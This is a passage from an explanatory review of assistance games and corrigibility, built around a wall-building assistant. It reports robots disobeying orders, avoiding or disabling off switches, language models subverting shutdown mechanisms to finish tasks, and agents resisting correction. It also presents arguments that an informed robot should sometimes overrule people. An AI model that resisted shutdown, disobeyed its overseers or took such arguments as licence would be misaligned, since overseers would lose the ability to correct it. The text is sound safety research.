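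The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. (Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity with two standard quantities, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. The weaker VC condition also requires that the inputs aren't too concentrated.) Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives each policy in an approximate version of the class a weight, and usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights.
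2. It asks at random from time to time and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor.
3. It also asks whenever the mentor has never chosen the proposed action at a nearby input.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar inputs limit how bad each mistake can be. The algorithm's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks a question both tend to zero.

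The decline can be very slow. With n dimensions of input and T steps, the bound on the extra risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps in one dimension are about 100,000 questions and an extra risk of 1%. In ten dimensions, they are about 720,000 questions and an extra risk of around 50%. These are worst-case bounds, so a real task may be much easier.

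*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to tasks in which an action affects later situations, sometimes permanently. In these tasks the agent must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The proof separates the reward the agent loses by acting worse than the mentor in the situations it reaches from the reward it loses by reaching worse situations. The same algorithm keeps both losses small, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero.

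The researchers say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it requires a perfect measure of the distance between situations. They also note that a mentor may not always be available, a case that Liaw and Plaut later studied.

These agents learn what the mentor would do without inferring a reward, so a preference missing from Θ can't mislead them. But the list of possible policies and the description of the situation can also have gaps. The theory assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which in the wall example would include where the user is standing.

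The mentor also has to be safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

An assistant could also ask when a situation is unfamiliar, even if it has seen no unexplained behaviour. If a user puts up with a blocked view without reacting, the assistant has no behaviour to flag, but it might still ask before building an unfamiliar kind of wall. An assistant could use both triggers, though it would then ask more questions.

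### Obeying orders

Obedience keeps the assistant from drawing conclusions that the user didn't intend. If the user tells it to break one top block, an obedient assistant breaks that block and leaves the rest of the row alone. But an obedient assistant also repeats the user's mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

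In their model, a person who sometimes gives poor orders tells a robot what to do at each step. The robot infers the reward parameters from the orders and decides whether to comply. Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects from using its own judgement:

Δ = E[ R(robot's choice) − R(person's order) ]

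If the robot always obeys, Δ is zero. Milli and colleagues proved that when a robot has a correct model and acts on the average of its belief, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the person makes mistakes. To gain this advantage, the robot has to disobey some orders. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

This changes if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues removed features that the person cared about or added ones that the person didn't. Robots with extra features obeyed more than robots with the correct model and still ended up with the maximum advantage. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and Δ could be negative, meaning that people would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err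 towards too many features.

Missing features cause disobedience because the robot's reward model can't explain some orders. Suppose three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes (0, 0) the single best action, so a robot that acts on its estimate of the weights won't follow an order to take it.

An order to wait has the same problem in the wall example. Under each hypothesis, "tall" or "low", waiting is worth 0 and some block action is worth +1. Once the assistant favours either hypothesis, it has a reason to ignore the order, even though a user who wants to keep their view may have good reason to give that order.

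Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. Their robot obeys every order during a trial period. For each order, it finds the weights that make that order alone most probable and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under those weights. With a complete set of features, its choice should nearly always match the order, since almost any order is best under some weights. If they match too rarely, the robot obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts using its own judgement.

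In simulations with randomly generated features, this robot, given a trial period of ten orders, did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But the simulated robot received an explicit order at every step. The wall-builder's sideways steps aren't orders, so an obedient assistant would have nothing to obey until the user told it what to do.

The test can also miss an error in the way the robot describes actions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), describes a hypothetical robot that records a better action and a worse one as the same action. The person always chooses the better one, so the robot's predictions appear perfect and it passes the test. It then performs the worse action repeatedly.

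A building assistant could make this mistake if it recorded "place a block" without noting whether the block covered the user's view. If the user ordered only blocks that left the view open, the assistant's reward model would seem to explain every order well.

### Would an uncertain assistant choose to defer?

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, examines when a robot would let a person stop it because doing so serves the robot's own goal of helping, rather than because its designer programmed in a fallback. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0, and the action is worth U, which only the person knows.

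Suppose the next block is worth +1 to the user with probability 80% and −4 with probability 20%. Placing it at once has an expected value of 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 4 = 0. If the robot proposes it and the user chooses perfectly, the user allows the good block and stops the bad one, which gives 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8. In general, the gain from proposing the action over the better of the robot's other two options is

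min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U might be either good or bad.

A user who makes mistakes weakens the robot's incentive to ask. At β = 1, a user allows a block worth +1 about 73% of the time and one worth −4 about 2% of the time. Proposing the block is then worth about 0.57, which is still better than placing it at once. But if the robot thinks the chance of harm is only 1%, placing the block is worth 0.95 and proposing it only 0.72, so the robot acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is driving to preschool.

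For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the incentive to wait as

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot is more willing to wait if it is uncertain and the person's choices track the action's value, and less willing if it has a strong opinion and expects the person to overrule it.

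Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach similar conclusions in a version where the robot learns from the person's choices. The robot always stays under supervision if the person is fully rational, but if the person has limited rationality, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want.

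Neither result helps if the assistant's uncertainty doesn't cover the preference that matters. In the wall example, a block in a lower row is worth +1 under every θ, so an assistant that assumes a perfect user is indifferent between placing the block and proposing it. If it assumes β = 1, it expects to lose 0.27 by proposing the block, because it treats every refusal as a mistake. The assistant therefore has the least reason to defer when its model is missing a relevant preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this kind of model error to future work.

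### Off switches with a faulty reward

Carey built a small game to show how such an error can defeat an off switch. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 10%, a programming error makes the robot value the risky option at 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot always takes the risky option, whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ = 1, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. The reward in the other games is at most 2, so the expected reward is negative whatever the person does.

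Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing. Carey then considered several repairs:

- If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe option first and then shut down any robot that takes the risky one. The expected reward rises to 0.9.
- If the robot can reach the risky option without passing the point where the person can shut it down, the faulty robot takes that route and the expected reward is negative again.
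- If the designer adds a large reward for shutting down, the faulty robot shuts down, but so does the correct one, and the person gains nothing.
- If shutting down earns exactly as much as the robot would expect from continuing, the result depends on trifles. The robot leaves the switch alone if avoiding it costs a little, and avoids it if avoiding it pays a little.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify, even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot should also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and preferably a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game, but he doesn't construct one.

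Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, so that no gain on the task, however large, can outweigh them. They cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Strict priority would remove the trade-off between finishing the task and shutting down, but the designer still has to implement it correctly.

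The errors Carey studied were wrong signs rather than omitted preferences, though he expected many other kinds of error to cause similar trouble. An omitted preference can produce the same disobedience, because if every θ values a block at +1, no order can lower the assistant's estimate of that value.

An off switch also helps only as much as stopping does. It would prevent the next block from going up, but it wouldn't remove a wall that already blocks the view.

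### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, objects that uncertainty gives an AI only a temporary reason to accept correction. The AI defers because it expects to learn from people. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it will expect to do better by acting on its own conclusions. If the set of goals it started with was wrong, those conclusions will be wrong too, and people will no longer be able to correct it. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

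The wall-building assistant can get into this position. Twenty actions brought the odds of "low" to about 26 billion to 1 at β = 2. If the user now orders it to leave the top row alone, it has strong grounds to treat the order as a mistake. The user could try to correct it by replacing blocks, each of which divides the odds by 55. Six replacements would bring the odds back to about even, and a seventh would make "tall" more likely. The assistant would then rebuild the whole row, leaving no gap to see through.

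Defenders of assistance games have two main replies. One is that a fully informed assistant should sometimes overrule people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is right to ignore the child's order to stop on the motorway. Milli and colleagues' results support this, because a robot with a correct model disobeys only to do better for the person.

The other reply is that an assistant with a long future would have little reason to stop learning soon. If a day's delay reduces the value of a thousand-day project by 0.1%, then any question expected to improve the result by more than that is worth waiting a day to have answered.

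Both replies hold if the person's reward is in Θ. If it isn't, the assistant can learn all it can about the height of the wall and still learn nothing about the view. It will then see no value in further questions, because no answer it considers possible would change its plans. Defenders generally accept that a wrong model would undermine the guarantee, so the disagreement is largely about how accurate the model has to be.

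A designer can keep the assistant open to correction by building in a fixed shutdown rule, as Carey recommends. The designer could also reserve some probability for preferences outside Θ and specify how much harm violating one would do. The assistant can then compare its options without knowing what the missing preference is.

### When to switch

Let p be the probability that continuing the work would violate an omitted preference. Continuing is worth −4 if it violates one and 1 otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − p) · 1 − p · 4 = 1 − 5p. Asking is worth 0.8, assuming the user gives a useful answer and the interruption reduces the value by 0.2. Stopping is worth 0 if it prevents the harm. If stopping would leave existing harm in place, it is worth −4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is −4p.

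| p | Continue | Ask | Stop, if this prevents the harm | Stop, if the harm remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | −2 |

Asking is better than continuing if p is above 0.04. If nobody is available to ask and stopping would prevent the harm, stopping is better than continuing only if p is above 0.2. If the harm would remain after stopping, continuing is better by 1 − p, provided that further work doesn't make matters worse. If continuing would increase the loss from 4 to 6, stopping would be better for any p above one third.

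The assistant should therefore use more than one threshold for its fallbacks. It should ask on fairly weak evidence and stop only on stronger evidence, after checking that stopping would help.

The value of p is also lower than the probability that something is wrong with the model. Four sideways steps raised the probability of "none of these" from a prior of 1% to about 40%. But the user might be clumsy, or might have an omitted preference that the next block doesn't affect. If a quarter of such cases involve a preference that the block would violate, p is about 0.1, which is enough to justify a question but not a halt.

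More generally, if a question costs c and a violation costs H, asking is better than continuing when

p > c / (1 + H)

With c = 0.2 and H = 4, the threshold is 0.04. At exactly this threshold, an assistant asks 24 needless questions for every useful one. The needless questions lose 24 · 0.2 = 4.8 in total, and the useful one gains 4.8 by turning −4 into 0.8. A high rate of false alarms can therefore be acceptable, as long as the alarm leads to a question.

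The detector is much harder to justify if the assistant stops whenever it raises a flag. Suppose the next step would violate an omitted preference in 2% of cases, and the detector flags 90% of those cases and 10% of the others. In a thousand decisions it raises 116 flags, of which 98 are false. After a flag, the probability p of a violation is about 0.155, so continuing is worth 0.22, asking 0.8 and stopping 0. An assistant that stopped at every flag would therefore do worse than one with no detector.

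Those 116 questions may also wear the user out. If irritation raises the cost of a question from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold for asking rises from 0.04 to 0.1. The answers may get worse too. Suppose the user approves a fraction r of the proposals without reading them. Asking is then worth 0.8 − 5pr, and it beats continuing only if

p > 0.04 / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the threshold doubles to 0.08. If r is above 0.8 and stopping would prevent the harm, either continuing or stopping is always better than asking.

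Making the detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer omissions may therefore lead the user to stop reading the questions. Grouping questions can help. If one question with a penalty of 0.2 covers ten similar blocks, the penalty per block is 0.02 and the threshold falls to 0.004. But the user's answer has to hold for all ten, and an assistant whose reward model omits the view may group a block at eye level with nine at ground level.

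## Planning cautiously with an incomplete reward

When the user is absent or has stopped reading its questions, the assistant may still be able to keep working if it plans in a way that limits harm to preferences it can't represent. This requires a stand-in for the missing preference, such as the number of options an action removes or how unfamiliar its results are. The designer's choice of stand-in affects whether the wall-builder keeps their view.

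### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy was to hold every omitted attribute constant, which is hard to do without a list of them. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which needs no such list. It gives an agent several extra reward functions and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

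The agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect under extra reward i if it took action a now and then acted to maximise that reward. The fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to collect the extra rewards, compared with doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of that change. Turner and colleagues created the extra rewards by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1.

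In the wall example, suppose the assistant can fill a gap at eye level for a reward of +1, and the only extra reward gives 1 for every step that starts with the gap open. With γ = 0.996, the paper's default, keeping the gap open yields a total of 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. If the assistant fills the gap, it can reopen it at the next step and lose only about 1 of the 250. At the default λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 · 1/250, or about 0.003, which is much less than the +1 reward, so the assistant fills the gap.

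This extra reward suits the user almost perfectly, but the penalty is still negligible because Qᵢ measures what the assistant could do, and the assistant could easily reopen the gap. It will never actually reopen it, because it doesn't know that anyone wants the gap open.

If blocks set permanently, filling the gap would take away 249 of the 250, and the penalty would rise to about 0.67. The assistant would still have a net gain of 0.33, so it would fill the gap unless another block offered the same +1 at a lower penalty. AUP works best when the agent has a harmless way to do its task as well as a harmful one.

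### What counts as doing nothing

A designer can define the comparison with doing nothing in several ways, and some give the agent strange incentives. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to stop natural changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it might undo its own work. For example, a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

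At every step, AUP compares acting now with not acting now, so once the vase is safe, leaving it alone carries no penalty. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on increases what it can do.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds, each with one thing the agent should avoid: pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

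| Agent | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Crate, person, off switch |
| AUP, comparing with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP, comparing with never having acted | Vase |
| AUP, penalising only losses of ability | Off switch |
| AUP, looking only one step ahead | Off switch |
| Full AUP | None |

As few as five random rewards produced cautious behaviour, which supports the idea that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that AUP also works in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules.

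In the wall-builder's case, the stepwise comparison gives the assistant no reason to reopen the gap once it is filled, because leaving it filled carries no penalty. Stopping has the same drawback when the wall already blocks the view.

### Acting before the reward is known

AUP's designers chose its penalty on intuitive grounds. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* derives a similar penalty from an assistance game with delayed specification. The assistant starts with a prior over reward functions and learns nothing about the true one until the person reveals it in full. The problem is how the assistant should act while it waits, assuming the person has the same probability p of revealing the reward function at every step.

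Let R̄(s) be the average reward of state s under the prior, and let V_R(s) be the most discounted reward that the assistant could obtain from s if it knew that the true reward was R. The paper proves that the best policy before the reveal maximises

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V_R(s)]

with discount factor (1 − p)γ. The first term rewards acting well on present beliefs, and the second rewards being in a good position when the true reward arrives.

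The penalty follows in two steps. Dividing by (1 − p) doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does subtracting the value the assistant would have had if it had done nothing since the start, because its choices can't affect that amount. The result, for the state sᵢ at step i, is

R̄(sᵢ) − p / (1 − p) · E[ V_R(sᵢ^∅) − V_R(sᵢ) ]

where sᵢ^∅ is the state at step i if the assistant had done nothing. The assistant therefore pays for any loss in its ability to satisfy the rewards it might later receive. In this version, the comparison with doing nothing has no effect on the best policy. In AUP it does, because AUP takes the absolute value of each change.

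Suppose closing a gap in the wall is worth +1 per step to 90% of users and −4 per step to the 10% who want the view. An open gap is worth 0 to everyone, and γ is 0.9.

| State of the gap | Average reward per step | Expected value once the reward is known |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 8.1 |
| Closed with removable blocks | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Closed permanently | 0.5 | 5 |

Removable blocks are best for any p. If the assistant has only permanent blocks, it should close the gap when p is below about 14% and otherwise wait. An assistant that doesn't expect to hear from the user for a long time has little to gain by keeping its options open. The paper shows that, in the limit, maximising the average reward is optimal.

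In this game Θ contains every possible reward over states, so it includes a preference for the view as long as the state records where the player is standing. But the prior also has to give that preference a reasonable weight. If it gave 0% instead of 10%, the assistant would immediately close the gap for good. The paper acknowledges that such a prior is hard to specify. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy, the game also relies on the person knowing everything they care about.

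Another danger is that the derived penalty protects the assistant's own abilities. The paper warns that an agent sharing an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it, to better pursue its current objective. AUP's penalty on gains in ability is meant to counter this.

The paper also tested AUP on the crate and pacing-person gridworlds, with the true reward arriving after ten steps. Over 1,000 random rewards, the AUP agent scored higher than an ordinary agent on 78% of them in the crate world but only 49% in the pacing-person world, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. On a reward that penalised the side effect, AUP's advantage was 472 points in one world and 495 in the other. On the opposite reward, it lost only 2 and 20 points. AUP therefore left the agent able to do well under either reward, although the tests covered only worlds small enough to solve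 exactly.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function has particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. Her tests contain no lava, so her reward function omits it. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive straight through lava the first time it encounters any.

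Inverse reward design treats the written reward, with weights w̃, as evidence about the intended weights w. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they tested:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp( β · w · φ̃ )

Here φ̃ lists the average feature totals that a robot following w̃ would produce in the test environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine this likelihood with a prior over w. The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. One approximation treats the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test environment as β expert demonstrations.

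Suppose a building assistant's reward has two features, correct blocks and blocked views, and its designer wrote the weights (1, 0). In every test, the player stood outside the building site, so no block obstructed their view. The total for blocked views was 0 whatever reward the assistant followed, so the weight on that feature drops out of the formula. The assistant's belief about this weight stays at the prior, which might give equal probability to −2, 0 and +2.

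If the weight on correct blocks is known to be 1, a correct block at eye level is worth −1, 1 or 3. The average is 1, so an assistant that maximises expected reward places the block. An assistant that plans for the worst case leaves it out, because −1 is less than the 0 it gets for doing nothing. Worst-case planning gave no protection earlier, when every reward in Θ ignored the view. It works here because the assistant has a feature for the view and is uncertain about that feature's weight.

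Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in gridworlds with and without an indicator for lava. In the harder version, without the indicator, the robot had to work from raw observations in which each type of terrain looked different. In the paper's examples, the robot went around the lava, and when two sensors disagreed about which squares were targets, it went to a square that both identified as a target. The paper reports that the method substantially outperformed following the written reward literally.

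This approach can still fail if the designer's tests include the problem but the designer overlooks it. If the player's view was often obstructed during testing and the designer looked only at the number of correct blocks, the assistant would treat the lack of a penalty in the reward as evidence that obstructed views don't matter. The assistant also needs observations that show the problem, and a record of the blocks alone wouldn't show that the view was obstructed.

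There is also more than one way to define the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists planning for the worst reward in each state, planning for the worst reward over a whole course of action, and comparing rewards with a baseline. These can lead to opposite actions. Suppose the block is already in place and the assistant is deciding whether to remove it:

- If it looks at total reward, counting from before the block went up, leaving the block has a worst case of −1 and removing it gives 0, so it removes the block.
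- If it measures the change from leaving things alone, removing the block gives 1, −1 or −3, depending on the weight. The worst case is −3, so it leaves the block in place.

The first assistant restores the view without learning that the user wanted it, but it would also remove any other block that had an unfamiliar effect, even if the user was happy with it.

### Choosing which side effects to ask about

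Planning for the worst case often means doing nothing, since almost any useful action has some chance of doing harm. Minimax regret is a less cautious rule. For each possible reward, the assistant calculates each plan's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best plan for that reward. It then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose finishing a wall adds 10 to the reward. The wall will block the user's view, which subtracts 14 if the user cares about the view, and crush a flower bed, which subtracts 3 if the user cares about the flowers. The assistant can build the wall or do nothing.

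| What the user cares about | Value of building | Regret of building | Regret of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Flower bed | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| View | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | −7 | 7 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises worst-case value does nothing, because building could be worth −7. An assistant that uses minimax regret builds, because its largest possible regret is 7 if it builds and 10 if it does nothing.

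The assistant can use the same calculation to choose which question to ask first. If it asks about the view, either answer determines the best action (build if the user doesn't care about the view, do nothing if they do), so the largest regret falls to 0. If it asks about the flower bed and the user cares about it, the largest regret is still 7. Only the question about the view is therefore worth interrupting the user for.

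*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared the two rules in experiments where a system learned a reward by asking questions. Minimax regret produced policies that scored much better on the true reward, but planning for the worst value took much less computation. The system can also use the largest remaining regret to decide when it can stop asking.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh applied minimax-regret querying to side effects in 2018. Turner and colleagues describe this method as a whitelist of constraints, and say that in their own setting they can't assume a designer can specify every relevant constraint. A whitelist has a safer default than a list of forbidden effects, because the assistant may change only what someone has approved. But if the assistant's description of the world leaves out someone's view, for example, the assistant can't treat blocking that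 view as forbidden or ask whether it's allowed.

### Keeping more distance as confidence falls

The detection flag switches the assistant from one way of acting to another. Confidence-aware prediction instead uses β to adjust the robot's behaviour gradually. The robot forecasts what the person will do next, and a lower β makes the forecast less certain, so the robot leaves the person more room.

Suppose a robot passes someone who is walking towards a door. Going x metres to the side of the direct path costs the person x²/2, so the Boltzmann-rational model gives

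P(x) ∝ exp( −βx² / 2 )

This is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√β. To stay beyond 99% of the person's possible positions, the robot must keep 2.58/√β metres from the direct path. That is about 0.5 metres at β = 25 and 2.6 metres at β = 1.

A robot that is unsure of β can average over its belief. If it considers only β = 25 and β = 1, the distance it needs changes as follows:

| Probability of β = 1 | Distance needed |
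|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52 m |
| 1% | 0.57 m |
| 10% | 1.64 m |
| 50% | 2.33 m |
| 100% | 2.58 m |

The robot starts to move away long before it is sure its model is wrong. It doesn't need to know why the person left the expected path. If they are avoiding a puddle that the robot can't see, the extra distance is just as useful.

In a corridor three metres wide, with the person walking along the middle, the robot can stay at most 1.5 metres away. It would have to stop once the probability of β = 1 reached about 7%, because it would have no room to keep increasing its distance gradually.

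This kind of caution works because the robot's reward function already penalises collisions, and the robot is uncertain only about where the person will be. In the wall example, a low β would make the assistant less certain where the player will walk, so it might leave more space around them. That could keep the view open by luck, but the assistant would still build a tall wall five metres away, which can't hit anyone and can easily block the view.

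### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant could also give up on learning what the person wants and try to increase what they are able to do. *AvE*, by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), measures this with empowerment:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of T actions by the person, S_T is the state that follows, and I is mutual information, which measures how much an observer can learn about the resulting state from the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If the results of actions are deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. The assistant's reward is any ordinary task reward plus c · E(s), where c sets the weight on empowerment.

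Du and colleagues first used a gridworld in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and an assistant could move the blocks. They compared an assistant that used empowerment with one that inferred the person's goal from a list. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
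|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two goals including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two goals without the true one | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when its list was short and correct. When the list was wrong or too long, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. The wall-builder who gives up and accepts a low wall also gives their assistant no further evidence.

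Empowerment takes too long to calculate in real time for harder tasks, so Du and colleagues used the variance of the final positions in ten random simulations as a rough substitute. Twenty people tested it in Lunar Lander, a video game in which they steered a spacecraft to a landing site that the software assistant couldn't see. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it. They also said the bonus made parts of the task easier, but their ratings of how much control they had didn't differ significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

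The assistant mostly helped by keeping the craft steady. With too much weight on empowerment, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can move to more places than a landed one.

The random simulations work poorly in more complex tasks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead trains neural networks to estimate how much the person's present action affects later states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. It calls the discounted total of this influence effective empowerment. In versions of the gridworld with more blocks, the new method did much better than AvE, which did worse than a random assistant. The new method also scored highest in three layouts of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that inferred a reward. The human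 partner in Overcooked was a program that imitated human play, so these results don't show how real people would respond.

The paper also proves a link between empowerment and reward:

√E ≤ (β / e) · J

Here E is effective empowerment, e is about 2.718, and J is the average reward of a Boltzmann-rational person over many possible reward functions. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for J. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state, that the horizon is long enough, and that the possible rewards are spread uniformly over states. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, as AUP does on its random extra rewards. A particular person's rewards aren't spread uniformly, so that person can lose out while the average rises. The paper gives the example of a couple who have a child and lose many of their holiday options, where an assistant that protected those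 options would be working against the couple.

For the wall-builder, the result depends on what the state records. If it records only the player's position, and the player can stay put or step in four directions, their one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. A block directly in front of them removes one option and lowers it to 2 bits. The assistant would therefore refuse to place a block worth +1 if c were above about 3.1. But a glass block would lower empowerment by the same amount, and a stone wall three steps away wouldn't lower it at all.

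Recording what the player sees wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the player can look in four directions and each shows something different, they have 2 bits of empowerment. When a wall blocks one direction, they see stone there, which still differs from the other three views, so their empowerment stays at 2 bits. It falls only when two directions look the same.

Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. In simulations, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that an assistant trained to help a user could put a bystander in a position where all of the bystander's actions led to the same result. For example, a wall-building assistant that clears a path for its user might pile the spare blocks in front of a neighbour.

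Since empowerment is slower than goal inference when the goals are known, Du and colleagues suggest combining the two. In their failed trials, switching to empowerment would have made the assistant move the block away, because the block also limited where the person could go. A flag for poorly explained behaviour could trigger this switch. The switch would free a player whom the assistant had walled in, but it would not remove a wall that blocked the player's view if the player could walk around it.

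## Adding the missing preference to the model

An assistant that only falls back to safe actions stays cautious for as long as the preference is missing from its reward model. It may keep asking about every block at eye level, because the answers don't change the model. To stop asking, it has to add the view to Θ. A flag doesn't describe what to add, so the user has to describe it or the assistant has to guess.

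### Teaching a feature from high to low

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let the person teach the missing feature directly. In their example, a robot carries a cup over a laptop and someone pushes the arm away, but the robot has no feature for the laptop. The method has five steps:

1. The robot estimates its situational confidence β̂ from the push. If β̂ is above the threshold ε, it updates its weights as usual. If not, it asks for help.
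2. The person gives several feature traces. A trace is a movement from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. Here, the person places the arm over the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.
3. A neural network learns a new feature φ from the traces. Its input is the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects, and its output is a number between 0 and 1.
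4. The robot adds φ to its list of features with a weight of 0.
5. The robot goes back to the original push, uses it to update the weights, and plans a new path.

The network learns from comparisons. For any two states s and s′ in a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value, and the training assumes that people get this order right with probability

P(s before s′) = exp(φ(s)) / ( exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)) )

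The starting points of different traces should also have similar values, and so should the end points. A few traces therefore provide a lot of training data. Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in the paper, give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of matching start or end points.

Step 5 uses the earlier rule for physical corrections with w = 1, but updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which after step 4 is the new feature. Suppose φ sums to 12 along the planned path and 4 along the path after the push. With α = 0.05, the penalty weight for being over the laptop rises from 0 to 0.05 · (12 − 4) = 0.4.

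The usual alternative to traces is to ask for complete demonstrations and train a network to predict the whole reward from the raw state. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared the two methods on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with one missing feature. They gave the alternative the known features and longer recordings, but the reward it learned was less accurate at every amount of data they tried. A demonstration has to show both what matters and how much it matters, while a trace only has to show what matters.

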